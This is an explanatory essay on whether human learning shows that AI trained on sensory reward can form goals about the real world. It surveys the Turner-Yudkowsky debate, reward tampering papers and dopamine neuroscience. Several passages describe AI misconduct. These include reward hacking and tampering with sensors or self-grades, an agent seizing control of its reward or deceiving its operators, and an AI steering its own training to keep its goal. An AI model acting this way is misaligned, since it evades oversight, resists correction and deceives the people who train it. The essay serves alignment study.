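# Humans as Evidence That Sensory Reward Can Yield Goals About the Real World

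## What separates a goal about the world from a goal about experience?

Brains and AI systems have access to the world only through their inputs, and they learn from the signals they receive. A child who touches a hot stove learns from the pain, and a robot may learn from a number that a program computes from the robot's camera images. Yet people seem to want things that lie beyond their own senses. A parent whose child is away from home wants the child to be safe, not just to hear that the child is safe. AI safety researchers disagree about what this implies for machines. Some, such as Alex Turner, treat people as proof that a system trained only on what it observes can develop goals about the world itself. Others, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, reply that the human case shows only that this can happen by accident. The disagreement rests on the distinction between goals about the world and goals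 about experience.

### A diamond and a camera

Suppose an agent, a system that chooses actions by their expected results, has the job of making one diamond in a closed room. Diamonds are a stock example in this literature because it is physically clear what counts as one, which is why *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) uses them. The agent sees the room only through a camera, and each camera image is an observation. Whether the room contains a diamond is a latent state, meaning a fact about the world that the agent does not observe and must infer from its observations. It makes these inferences, and predicts what will happen next, using an internal representation called a world model.

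The agent also receives a reward, a number that training uses to make some behavior more likely and other behavior less likely. Here, a program checks the camera image and gives a reward of 1 if it shows a diamond and 0 if it does not. This is a sensory reward because it is computed from what reaches the system through its senses or body rather than directly from the state of the world.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent picks the plan with the highest expected utility, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. A world-directed goal is a utility function U(s), where s is the state of the world. Whether it is satisfied depends on the state of the world, even if the agent never finds out. An experience-directed goal is a utility function U(o), where o is the agent's observation. Whether it is satisfied depends on what the agent perceives or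 feels, whatever the world is like. For the diamond, U(s) is 1 if the room contains a diamond, and U(o) is 1 if the image shows one.

Suppose the agent has two plans. Plan A runs a furnace that makes a diamond with probability 0.7, and the camera accurately shows whether it worked. Plan B puts a picture of a diamond in front of the camera. This produces a convincing image with probability 0.95 but never makes a diamond.

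| | Chance of a diamond | Chance of a diamond image | Expected U(s) | Expected U(o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Plan B | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |

The world-directed agent runs the furnace and the experience-directed agent puts up the picture.

Without plan B, the two agents make the same choices. As long as the camera is accurate, the chance of seeing a diamond equals the chance that there is one, so the two utility functions give every plan the same score. If we add a plan C, a worse furnace that succeeds half the time, both agents still choose A, and watching a thousand such choices would not reveal which agent is which. Even with plan B available, they may choose the same plan. If the furnace improves until it works 97 times in 100, the experience-directed agent will make real diamonds too, because the furnace is now the surer way to get the image.

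Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Environmental goals* describes the same structure, with an apricot on a plate in place of the diamond. In its formal version, designers first restrict the agent to a narrow range of actions. Within that range, some variables in the environment stay at zero, and while they do, reward arrives exactly when the apricot is there. Later the range widens, those variables start to change, and some of them bring reward more easily than apricots do. The designers want the agent to use its wider range of actions to get apricots more effectively. Yudkowsky expected that an agent trained by standard methods would instead switch to the easier source of reward, though nobody had tested the toy problem when the article appeared.

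### Observations as evidence

An agent with goals about the world still needs its camera to find out what state the world is in. But it can also care about things it can't currently see. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard gives the example of his dogs. They were out of sight, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen and, since they were making no sound, resting. He cared about their happiness and judged it using a mental model built from past observations.

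Hibbard's proposal for machines has the same two steps. The agent infers a model of its environment from everything it has seen and done, then computes utility from the model. If the model allows several hidden states, the agent weights the utility of each by its probability. For the diamond, the result is the probability that a diamond exists, given the agent's whole history.

That history includes the agent's actions, which affect what it should conclude from an image. Suppose the agent has run the furnace but thinks there is a one in ten chance that a prankster has covered the lens with a picture of a diamond. An image of a diamond will appear with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73. The probability that the image appears and a diamond exists is 0.70, so on seeing the image the agent should raise its confidence in the diamond from 0.70 to 0.70 / 0.73, or about 0.96. After plan B, the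 same image should not change the agent's confidence, because the agent knows it put the picture there itself.

A goal about the world requires a world model that distinguishes a real outcome from one that only looks the same. Even if a system predicts images well, it may not be easy for anyone else to find that distinction inside it. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this problem using a system that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. Its operators want to know whether the system expects the diamond to stay there or expects a thief to leave a fake or tamper with the cameras, but the predicted images can be identical. ARC's approach is therefore to look inside the system and check whether the usual explanation for a steady image still holds.

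A goal about experience can also be written as a function of the world's state s, because the camera and the image on its sensor are part of the world. The function only has to depend on the sensor and nothing else. Everitt and Hutter raised this problem in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016): if the feature of the state that an agent values is the reward signal itself, the agent gets full utility from a state in which it has fixed that signal at its maximum. Writing utility as a function of s therefore doesn't guarantee that the goal is about anything beyond the sensor. If changing only the image, while the diamond stays the same, changes the agent's utility, then its goal is not simply about the diamond.

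### Reward tampering

Plan B is reward tampering, which means getting the reward signal by interfering with the sensors or the signal itself, without producing the outcome the designers meant the signal to track. This is also called wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves and neglected food.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides tampering by where the agent interferes. The agent may alter the program that turns images into reward, or corrupt that program's input. The paper illustrates corrupted input with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds toward a goal area and earns reward for the diamonds it can see there. On certain squares, it can add fake diamonds to its own view, like pictures taped to the lens. It earns the most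 reward by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

They distinguished this from cases where an agent exploits a badly written reward rule while the sensors and program work as built. If the program rewarded anything that glittered, an agent might fill the room with tinsel. An agent that wanted tinsel in the room would have a goal about the world, though not the one its designers intended.

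Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, worked out how much a sensory reward favors tampering in a simple case. The designers intend a reward R*(s) that depends on the latent state, but the agent receives a reward R(o) that depends on observations. Rewards range from 0 to 1. A tampering action is always available and always gives a reward of 1, while honest work gives an average of at most r per step, with r below 1. The agent multiplies rewards by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step it must wait.

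Tampering forever is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). One honest step followed by the best possible future is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Tampering now is therefore better by at least 1 − r, however patient the agent is. In the furnace example, r is 0.7, so the agent gives up 0.3 with each honest step.

The proof makes the strong assumption that tampering is always possible and never fails. An earlier argument allows for some doubt. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* describes a hypothetical "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. In Hibbard's summary, an agent that thinks the box exists with probability p can expect a reward of at least p from trying to use it. If it doesn't try, it can expect at most p times its average reward without tampering, plus 1 − p. If that average is 0.7, trying to use the box is guaranteed to have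 the higher expected reward once p exceeds about 0.77. Exploring the environment can push p that high.

*MONA* (2025), a paper on agents that exploit their reward over many steps, gives a working example. An agent on a grid receives a reward of 1 for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. If the agent first pushes a block in front of the camera, the episode continues and the agent can collect the reward more than once. The researchers computed this behavior with value iteration, which works backward from rewards to the best action in every state, so the example shows which behavior earns the most reward. A system that learns by trial and error might never find it.

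### What trained the agent, and what the agent wants

That gap between what would get the most reward and what a system has learned often leads people to confuse the signal that trained an agent with what the agent now wants. The essay *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the success metric that guides learning, such as the output of a reward function, from the target states the agent ends up pursuing. The reward in the diamond example is sensory by construction, but this does not imply that the trained agent has the goal U(o).

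Turner makes this point in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and decisions led to it, and that these need not have been about reward. For example, someone who goes out for pizza may have been thinking about friends and the way to the restaurant. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers reward without the pizza to pizza without the reward. In the closed room, the equivalent choice is between a diamond with no reward and a reward with no diamond.

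Training on plan A alone cannot determine how the agent would choose. Both kinds of agent earn 0.7 on average, so the reward favors neither. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris note more generally that several rival predictions about what AI systems will want have the same justification, that a system with any of those motives would behave in ways that training rewards. Which goal emerges then depends on other factors, including credit assignment, the process that determines which representations and actions a reward strengthens.

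Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, drew a more worrying conclusion from the same ambiguity. If we send an agent a large reward to tell it that something about the world pleases us, it may conclude that sending the reward is itself what pleased us, and no observation can refute this. They argue that an idealized agent would therefore have a reason to take control of the reward.

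Defining the goal over the world model, as Hibbard proposed, does not remove the ambiguity either. Demski explains why in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, using a system that learns from labeled examples what counts as building a bridge. The hypothesis "a bridge is whatever people labeled as a bridge in these examples" will always fit the examples at least as well as the intended one.

When a model can tamper with its reward during training, training can directly reinforce the tampering. Africa and Ting trained two small language models on short tasks, in one condition using each model's grade for its own answer as its reward. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote summaries in this condition, its reward climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy was near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under outside grading. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since the models also overrated their summaries,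 though by less, when the grade had no effect on reward. A model that always gives itself a top grade may simply have learned a habit, so the result doesn't establish that it wants high grades in any richer sense.

A well-behaved model and a reward-seeking one can act identically while a grader is watching, so identifying a model's motive requires a situation in which the two would act differently. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) creates one by training two copies of a model on documents that imply opposite things about what the grader rewards. In each case, another authority, such as the developer, prefers the reverse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues then check whom each copy follows. This test does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval as a means to something else.

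### Wentworth's pointers problem

John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* is the most developed statement of the view that human goals are about the world. Wentworth starts from the fact that a person's world model consists mostly of things inferred from sense data. Eyes receive light, and the mind infers trees, cars and other people. Wentworth argues that human values are functions of these inferred things, called latent variables, and concern their actual states rather than the person's estimates of them. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. People can also value the happiness of strangers they will never meet or even think about.

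A goal about states is harder to distinguish from a goal about estimates than from a goal about images, because any agent has to act on its estimates. In the diamond example, a plan D could be to put up the picture and then erase all memory of having done so. Afterward the agent will see what looks like a diamond and, remembering no picture, will probably believe it is real. An agent whose goal is to hold that belief should rate plan D highly. A world-directed agent judges the plan using what it knows before the erasure, and gives it a score of zero.

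Wentworth asks how the inputs to a person's values can be both the real state of the world and concepts from that person's own, possibly mistaken, model. For example, someone might want ghosts to be happy, not merely to seem happy, but if ghosts do not exist, nothing in the world could satisfy that desire. The "pointers problem" is to explain which things in the world, if any, the variables in a mind's model correspond to, and what makes them correspond. This looks easy for diamonds but not for friendship or a good life, and a designer who wants a machine to serve a person's values needs some answer for those too.

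Wentworth's claim about what people value and Hibbard's story about the dogs both rest on introspection, but introspection also suggests that people sometimes value the experience itself. In a footnote, Turner guesses that most people about to eat a pizza would rather have the pleasure without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. This is compatible with Wentworth's view if people have goals of both kinds. Someone may want a pizza mainly for the taste and still want their child to be safe, whether or not they ever find out.

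## Why are humans cited in the argument over AI goals?

Most of the dispute over what humans prove is in a few essays from 2022 and 2023. One of them, Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), lists reasons to expect that an AI far smarter than people, built with current methods, would kill everyone. Items 18 and 19 concern sensory reward, and in item 19 he grants that humans did end up with goals about their surroundings. The same year, Turner and Quintin Pope made that fact the starting point of a research program.

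### Items 18 and 19

Suppose human operators reward an AI by pressing a button when they like what it has done. According to item 18, the button press is not reliable evidence that the AI did what they wanted, because the AI could get the same signal by deceiving the operators or replacing them at the button. Yudkowsky thinks this would be fatal even if training worked perfectly and the AI wanted exactly the states of the world in which it receives the reward.

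Training adjusts a system to raise its reward or to lower a loss function, which scores its errors. In item 19, Yudkowsky makes the more general point that nobody knows how to use rewards, loss functions or sensory inputs to make a system's goals point at particular things in its environment that it does not sense directly. On paper, current methods can at best give a system goals that are direct functions of its sense data and reward, and he thinks a powerful system with any such goal would be deadly. For example, no known test of a webcam's image can guarantee that the people outside the frame are safe.

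Yudkowsky cites humans in item 19 to qualify his argument. He allows that a system's goals could point at something in the environment "by accident", and says that human goals ended up pointing to the environment "at least partially", though humans also have many inward-directed motives.

An accidental goal in this sense can still have causes, but nobody knew how to produce it on purpose. In item 17 Yudkowsky complains that there is no general method for putting a particular inner property into a system or for checking that it is there. He also says at the start of *AGI Ruin* that he isn't calling anything on the list impossible in principle. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence (one whose goals are safe for the people who built it) in six months. Item 19 is therefore a claim about what engineers know how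 to do, and the fact that humans have goals about the world can't refute it.

Items 16 and 19 make more sense as two sides of a dilemma. They can look inconsistent because item 19 is about a system that wants reward, while in item 16 Yudkowsky argues that training a system hard on an exact loss function does not make it pursue that loss function. In the diamond room, if training gives the agent the goal of getting what the program rewards, the agent puts up the picture. If training doesn't do that, the agent wants something else, such as diamonds, tinsel or the sound of the furnace, and its designers had no control over which.

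### Diamonds and protein computers

Turner and Pope start from Yudkowsky's diamond problem. The Arbital article they discuss is about how to make AIXI-tl, a mathematical idealization of an agent with limited computing time, maximize the amount of diamond in the universe. One approach would be to search the programs in the agent's world model for something that represents carbon atoms. Turner, who wrote the essay, accepts that such ideas are clever but sees no evidence that this is the right place to look. He compares proposing them to a friend suggesting that you look for your lost phone at a precise latitude and longitude.

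Some people, however, do care about diamonds. Their genes and experiences must have caused them to care, even if nobody yet knows how. There may be no way to make AIXI-tl care about diamonds at all. Turner credits Pope with the habit behind this argument, which is to ask how humans get through whatever alignment problem one is worried about.

In the essay's main thought experiment, an alien says its people dealt with the alignment problem some time ago. They built computers out of protein and trained them, as far as the alien remembers, with something like deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from reward. The reward signals were fairly crude and depended on sensory inputs, such as a circuit that fired when the sensors detected a certain carbohydrate. The aliens never worked out how to read the computers' world models, but some of the computers ended up with your values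 anyway. The alien can't promise that the approach works for greater intelligence or for other designs. Before leaving, it offers a few billion of the trained computers for inspection.

Turner and Pope think finding out how the aliens did it should become the top priority for many alignment researchers. The protein computers are people, so in their view researchers are already in this position.

The aliens in the story seem to have aimed at these values, whereas evolution produced humans without aiming at anything, as the authors acknowledge in a footnote. They consider the difference unimportant because their point is only that such computers exist. But it matters for item 19. If the aliens got these values on purpose, they have a method. The computers would still show that there is something to learn if nobody was aiming at the values, but we wouldn't know whether it could become a method.

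The authors want to understand the process that produces goals well enough to build an AI that makes diamonds, and then to adjust the process and get one that presses green buttons forever instead. They decline to argue that because things work out fairly well between people and dogs, they will probably work out with a slightly superhuman AI. Understanding how a person came to care about diamonds would mean knowing which reward circuits had to fire, how often and how precisely, and which concepts the person needed to have learned beforehand. Turner thought he would probably understand these things if he knew how to interpret the evidence, which implies that he did not understand them yet.

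Diamonds were arguably a poor choice of example. A critic commenting on the essay knew of nobody who valued diamonds for their chemical structure, and attributed the demand to marketing and the appeal of scarce status symbols. Turner answered that he felt a weak attraction to owning some. His answer doesn't settle much, since someone who wants a diamond to impress people may do just as well with a good fake. The argument requires an ultimate desire, meaning a desire for something for its own sake. A parent's desire for a child to be safe is a better candidate, and another reader made a similar point about real people and dogs.

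### Turner's reply to item 19

In January 2023 Turner, who publishes as TurnTrout, replied to several of Yudkowsky's items. His main objection draws on *Reward is not the optimization target*, and he now compares reward to a chisel that shapes how a system thinks. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs might first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't value lifted paws, but rewards them because they lead toward standing. Asking whether the treats faithfully represent the trainer's wishes would miss how the training works.

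So designers don't need a reward signal that would be safe for a system to maximize, which item 18 shows they lack. In response to item 19, Turner argues that if reward does not automatically become a system's goal, then nobody knows how to make a system care about its sense data or its reward either. He thinks the on-paper properties of reinforcement learning, properly understood, suggest that it gives agents goals about things in reality, and that these goals depend on which computations the reward strengthened.

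The human example is a good reply to the part of item 19 that treats goals about sense data as what current methods would produce if they worked. It does little to rebut the claim that nobody knows how to point a system at a chosen thing in its environment. If designers can't reliably produce either a goal about the camera image or one about the diamond, they have less control than item 19 supposed. Turner grants something close to this when he writes that we don't know that we know how to make superintelligent agents reliably learn values compatible with ours.

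Turner also disagrees with Yudkowsky's comparison, in item 16, of AI training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who mostly don't pursue that. He thinks AI training is much more like the way each person's reward circuitry produces that person's values, though he accepts that differences between brains and AI systems weaken this comparison too.

### The argument in steps

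None of these writers sets the argument out formally. A version that fits what Turner and Pope say is:

1. A person's brain learns from reward signals computed from what reaches it through the senses and the body.
2. Some people have world-directed goals that are ultimate desires, and not just means to pleasant experiences.
3. These goals formed through that learning, within the person's lifetime. The genes did not specify them directly.
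4. So a system that learns from sensory reward can come to have world-directed goals.
5. AI training resembles human learning in the respects that produced these goals.
6. So an AI system trained on sensory reward can come to have world-directed goals.

Step 4 follows from the first three steps, and one person who fits the description is enough to establish it. Yudkowsky's concession in item 19 comes close to accepting it. He differs over how much learning and genes each contributed to human goals, which affects whether AI training resembles human learning in the right way.

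The disagreement is easiest to see in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the transcript of a chatroom conversation between Yudkowsky and the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander asks why most children whose parents punish them for stealing come to object to stealing, when they could have learned only to avoid getting caught. Parents can punish only the thefts they discover, so the punishments fit both lessons. Yudkowsky answers that humans are born with a list of parts that experience can assemble into moral feelings. He compares this to animals that grow thicker fur in cold weather. The cold triggers the growth, but the animal needs complicated inborn machinery to respond this way, and another species in the same cold may not grow any extra fur.

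Alexander suggests an explanation that assumes less inborn structure. A five-year-old tries both never stealing and stealing only when it will go unnoticed, but is bad at judging when that is, keeps getting caught, settles on never stealing and never revisits the question. Yudkowsky rejects this, arguing that experimental psychology has found a lot of inborn structure. For example, people solve a certain logic puzzle better when it is framed as catching cheats than when it is framed in abstract symbols. That is some evidence for inborn help with detecting cheats, but it doesn't show where a child's aversion to stealing comes from, so Alexander could still be right about that.

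Alexander then asks whether engineers could copy whatever in the human brain turns punishment into a real rule against stealing. Yudkowsky says he thinks he understands that mechanism, but that knowing it does not solve his problems. He expects that no loss function, applied to a huge neural network, would produce anything like an evolved human with a childhood. Turner and Pope are betting that what we learn about the human mechanism would apply to AI, so this is probably the most important disagreement between the two sides.

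Steven Byrnes raises the same puzzle for machines in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. Penalizing an AI for lying sounds like a good idea, but the penalty applies only when the AI gets caught, so it is the same as penalizing the AI for getting caught lying, which sounds like a bad idea. Byrnes takes this as a reason to study reward functions, including the brain's. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximize it.

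### Possible, common, chosen or lasting

Even if all six steps hold, they show only that such goals can form. People who cite the human case may have any of four conclusions in mind, and the two sides disagree much more about some of these than about others.

| Conclusion | Yudkowsky | Turner and Pope |
|---|---|---|
| World-directed goals are possible | Concedes it | Assert it |
| They are common | Takes no clear position | Turner expects them by default |
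| A designer can choose which ones form | Says nobody knows how, but not that it is impossible | Hope to learn how |
| They survive great increases in ability | Expects alignment to break down | Turner gives a tentative argument that they can |

Turner told a critic of the 2022 essay that he thought agents would come to care about some parts of reality by default, and that the hard problem was getting them to care about specific parts. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he added that people's values have diverged from their reward signals billions of times, in slightly different learning setups. This shows that the result is reliable for humans. But people have nearly the same genes and the same kind of brain, so they are much weaker evidence of how often a different kind of learner would end up the same way.

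Yudkowsky can accept that world-directed goals are common. His standard example of a dangerous AI is one that wants paperclips, and he told Alexander that an AI whose goal concerned the external world would care only about real paperclips, not about what copies of itself perceive inside simulations. Such an AI would be a disaster even though its goal is world-directed. For safety, it is therefore more useful to ask whether designers can choose the goal. They may be able to even if the goal they want rarely forms by itself, just as breeders can reliably produce dogs that would be rare in the wild.

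The human case gives the least direct help on how to install a chosen goal. Parents and teachers influence what children come to care about, but nobody can pick a goal in advance and reliably install it. Yudkowsky mentions the Soviet attempt to raise a new kind of human as an example of how such projects fail. Turner and Pope would reply that they want to study the mechanism because nobody has worked it out yet.

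Whether a goal would survive large gains in ability is a separate question. In item 21, Yudkowsky argues that false beliefs get corrected because they lead to wrong predictions, but nothing similar corrects a goal that fits the training cases and goes wrong elsewhere. He therefore expects a system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. Turner replies with the example of an AI that comes to care mainly about bananas early in training. As the AI becomes more capable, it has a reason to steer its later training to preserve that goal, since losing it would mean fewer bananas. Turner calls this a reasonably strong case but not an airtight one. The argument assumes that the right goal is already in place, and the same reasoning would protect a wrong one. Humans provide little evidence either way, because no person has ever become vastly more intelligent, so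 we haven't been able to observe which goals survive.

### Later statements

Turner and Pope later proposed a mechanism called shard theory. Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, whose summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), illustrates the theory with a friend's smile. The smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend. Over time, this creates an influence on decisions that becomes active in similar situations. Pope's interview on the podcast AXRP (2023) included the question of whether a superhuman AI would look more like a collection of such influences or a single-minded maximizer.

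In 2023, Turner added a note to *Reward is not the optimization target* limiting its argument about reward to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a system's tendencies to act without using a model of the world to plan. People do plan with a world model, so the argument doesn't automatically apply to them. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, records a broader objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

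Turner (TurnTrout) makes a more important revision to the comparison with humans in a later essay on the AI models of 2025, where he withdraws his argument against systems coming to seek reward. He had reasoned that reward can only strengthen thoughts a system already has, and that a system would have no thoughts about reward early in training. This seemed to fit people, who come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. Language models, however, read huge amounts of text before reward training begins, so they already have the concept of reward, and training could strengthen it. Turner now considers direct reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reward training will not produce it spontaneously. He would count himself wrong if someone published a system that, after such training, tampers with its reward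 signal and chooses reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time.

Readers of the forum version, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, also questioned the evidence from humans. One suggested that many people would stimulate their own reward systems if they could do it reliably, and cited drug addiction. Another pointed to modern food, which rewards the brain more strongly than older diets did. If they are right, people may show restraint partly because they lack good opportunities for such rewards. But a person who gives in to a drug may still want their child to be safe, and step 2 requires only that some such goals exist.

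Turner has also objected to a human analogy. Commenting as TurnTrout on other researchers' work, he criticizes an illustration of reward hacking that used people who already want money, noting that an AI does not start out wanting reward.

Yudkowsky's side still cites humans too. Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that the book uses an analogy to humans and human evolution. According to the book's *Resources for Chapter 4*, the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" also deals with how AI training differs from natural selection. They still draw the analogy with evolution, which Turner had called far less informative than how individual people form their values.

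Academic work on agency has also addressed what reward is in humans. In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx described two requirements for anything that plays this role. It should be simple enough to be an innate signal that drives learning, and it should be something of basic value that a person tries to achieve. Turner in effect holds that one thing need not meet both requirements.

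## Do brains really learn from sensory reward?

The argument's first step is that the human brain learns from reward signals computed from input from the senses and the body. Most of the evidence comes from neurons in the midbrain that release dopamine, a chemical involved in strengthening and weakening connections between neurons. Neuroscientists know a good deal about how these neurons respond to reward but less about what the brain counts as reward, which is what the comparison with AI mostly depends on.

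### Dopamine and reward prediction error

Suppose a rat has learned that a light predicts food. If a sound starts to accompany the light, and food still follows, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. Leon Kamin first demonstrated this effect, called blocking, in the 1960s. It suggests that animals learn from reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. The rat already expects food when it sees the light, so there is no prediction error to teach it about the sound.

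*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) connected this idea to recordings from single neurons in monkeys. A monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, the neurons' firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice should have arrived. Between 55 and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways.

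Their explanation uses temporal difference learning, a method from computer science in which a system keeps revising its estimate of the reward to come. If V(t) is the estimate at time t, r(t) is the reward at that moment and γ is a discount factor, the prediction error is

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t).

We count the juice as 1 and ignore discounting. Before training, V is always 0, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the monkey still can't tell when the light will come on, but V jumps from 0 to 1 when it does. The error is then 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 at the light and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 at the juice. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. These values match the recordings.

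Dopamine signals could match prediction errors without causing learning, so Steinberg and colleagues repeated the blocking experiment in rats while activating their dopamine neurons (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*). The rats learned about the second cue, which they would normally have ignored. Other researchers found that briefly silencing the neurons had the effect of a disappointing outcome. Dudhabhate and Costa consider the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they think the field will probably soon either greatly improve the standard theory or abandon it.

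### Learning without reward

One reason is that dopamine neurons also respond to prediction errors unrelated to reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) presented rats with pairs of neutral cues, A followed by B and C followed by D, with no food. At first every cue produced a burst of dopamine. Over 12 trials, the bursts for B and D, which the rats could now predict, shrank faster and further than those for A and C. When the researchers reversed the order in a second group, so that B came before A, the response to B returned immediately.

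Later, the rats got food after B. They then checked the food port more during A than during C, although food had never followed either cue. The rats had learned how the cues were connected before any of them was paired with food, and they used that knowledge once B predicted food.

In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) found another dopamine signal in mice learning to choose a left or right port based on the pitch of a sound. In a region at the back of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, dopamine rose when a mouse made a movement it did not expect to make after hearing the sound. The size of the reward made no significant difference. When the researchers triggered the signal artificially, the mice tended to repeat whatever they had just done in response to that sound. A brain can apparently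 form a habit this way without registering whether the habit is rewarded, though the researchers' modeling suggests that the signal must work alongside the reward system to teach useful behavior.

Even the basic picture of learning from one reward after another may be wrong. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught thirsty mice that a tone meant sugar water. Mice that waited 60 seconds between trials needed an average of 94 trials to learn this, while mice that waited 600 seconds needed 8.8. Both groups took about the same total time, so nine out of ten of the first group's trials added almost nothing. In standard models, more pairings of tone and reward in the same time should produce more learning. Burke and colleagues explain the result with a different model, in which each reward prompts the animal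 to learn which cues came before it.

This work is compatible with the claim that brains learn from their inputs, but it suggests that they learn from more than reward. A brain also learns to predict neutral events, which helps it build the world model that any goal about the world requires. The first step of the argument is therefore safer if stated as the claim that people learn partly from sensory reward.

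### Taste, nutrition and the body

The formula for prediction error takes the reward r(t) as given. Juice is sweet, contains calories and relieves thirst, and the monkey experiment could not show which of these the brain treated as reward.

Researchers have separated taste from calories by studying mice with a genetic change that prevents them from tasting sweetness. *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling* (de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues, 2008) found that these mice can still develop a preference for sugar. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* later compared sugar with sucralose, a sweetener that provides no calories. Sweet-blind mice were given sugar on one side and sucralose on the other, on alternate days. Two control groups of these mice then showed preferences of 70% and 79% for the side where the sugar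 had been. In sweet-blind mice that had also lost a particular group of neurons in the hypothalamus, the preference was 50%, the level expected by chance. The evidence that these neurons matter is modest, because only one of the two comparisons with the controls passed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, but the control groups show that mice can learn from sugar they cannot taste.

Ordinary mice learn the same distinction. The review *Learning of food preferences* describes a 48-hour test by Tan and colleagues in which mice at first drank similar amounts of a glucose solution and an artificial sweetener, but strongly preferred the glucose by the end.

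Part of the signal comes from cells in the lining of the upper intestine. *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* (Buchanan, Rupprecht et al., 2022) found that these cells respond to both sugar and sweetener but use different chemical messengers to pass the two signals to the vagus nerve, which runs from the gut to the brain. Blocking the messenger for sugar removed the mice's preference for sugar. The vagus is probably not the only route, since several earlier teams cut its branches below the diaphragm and the animals still learned to prefer flavors paired with glucose.

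The gut's signal can also be wrong about nutrition. Buchanan and colleagues tested a modified sugar that enters cells the same way glucose does but that the body cannot use for energy. It still triggered the vagus nerve, and in Tan's two-bottle test mice came to prefer it to the sweetener, much as they had preferred glucose. So in this case the brain is not measuring nourishment directly. Like a better camera in the diamond room, the gut is harder to fool than the tongue, but a good enough fake can still fool it.

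Thirst involves a much slower signal. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, let thirsty mice drink for five minutes while recording from their dopamine neurons. About 22% of the neurons responded as the mice licked. Another wave, involving 39% of the neurons, began around ten minutes after the mice started drinking, when the bottle was gone and water was reaching the blood. When the mice drank salty water, which dehydrates them, the neurons responded during drinking but the later wave did not occur.

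In a separate test, Grove and colleagues used fluids whose taste and later effect on the body they could control independently. Mice quickly learned to prefer a fluid just because it rehydrated them. The mice didn't learn this preference if the researchers silenced their dopamine neurons after they drank.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning, a theory that Molinaro and Collins (2023) discuss in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, fits these results well. It assumes that the body has set points for quantities such as water and energy, and that the reward for a drink is how much closer it brings the body to its set point. Water therefore gives a thirsty mouse a positive reward, while salty water moves the mouse further from its set point and gives a negative one. Water is less rewarding to a mouse that isn't thirsty.

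Monkeys can value the same reward differently from one trial to the next. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024) trained monkeys to bid for juice. Their bids for identical amounts varied, and their dopamine responses varied with the bids. The brain also seems to estimate value separately for different needs. *Reward Bases* found that some dopamine neurons carry prediction errors mainly for one type of reward. With separate estimates for food and water, an animal that becomes thirsty can change its preferences immediately, without relearning them.

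Pain counts as negative sensory reward because it starts in nerve endings that respond to heat, pressure or damage. But its effect on the dopamine system is not simply the opposite of a pleasant reward's effect. In the 1997 recordings, puffs of air on the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not produce the bursts that juice did, and very few neurons responded to cues that predicted something unpleasant.

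### Information, curiosity and chosen goals

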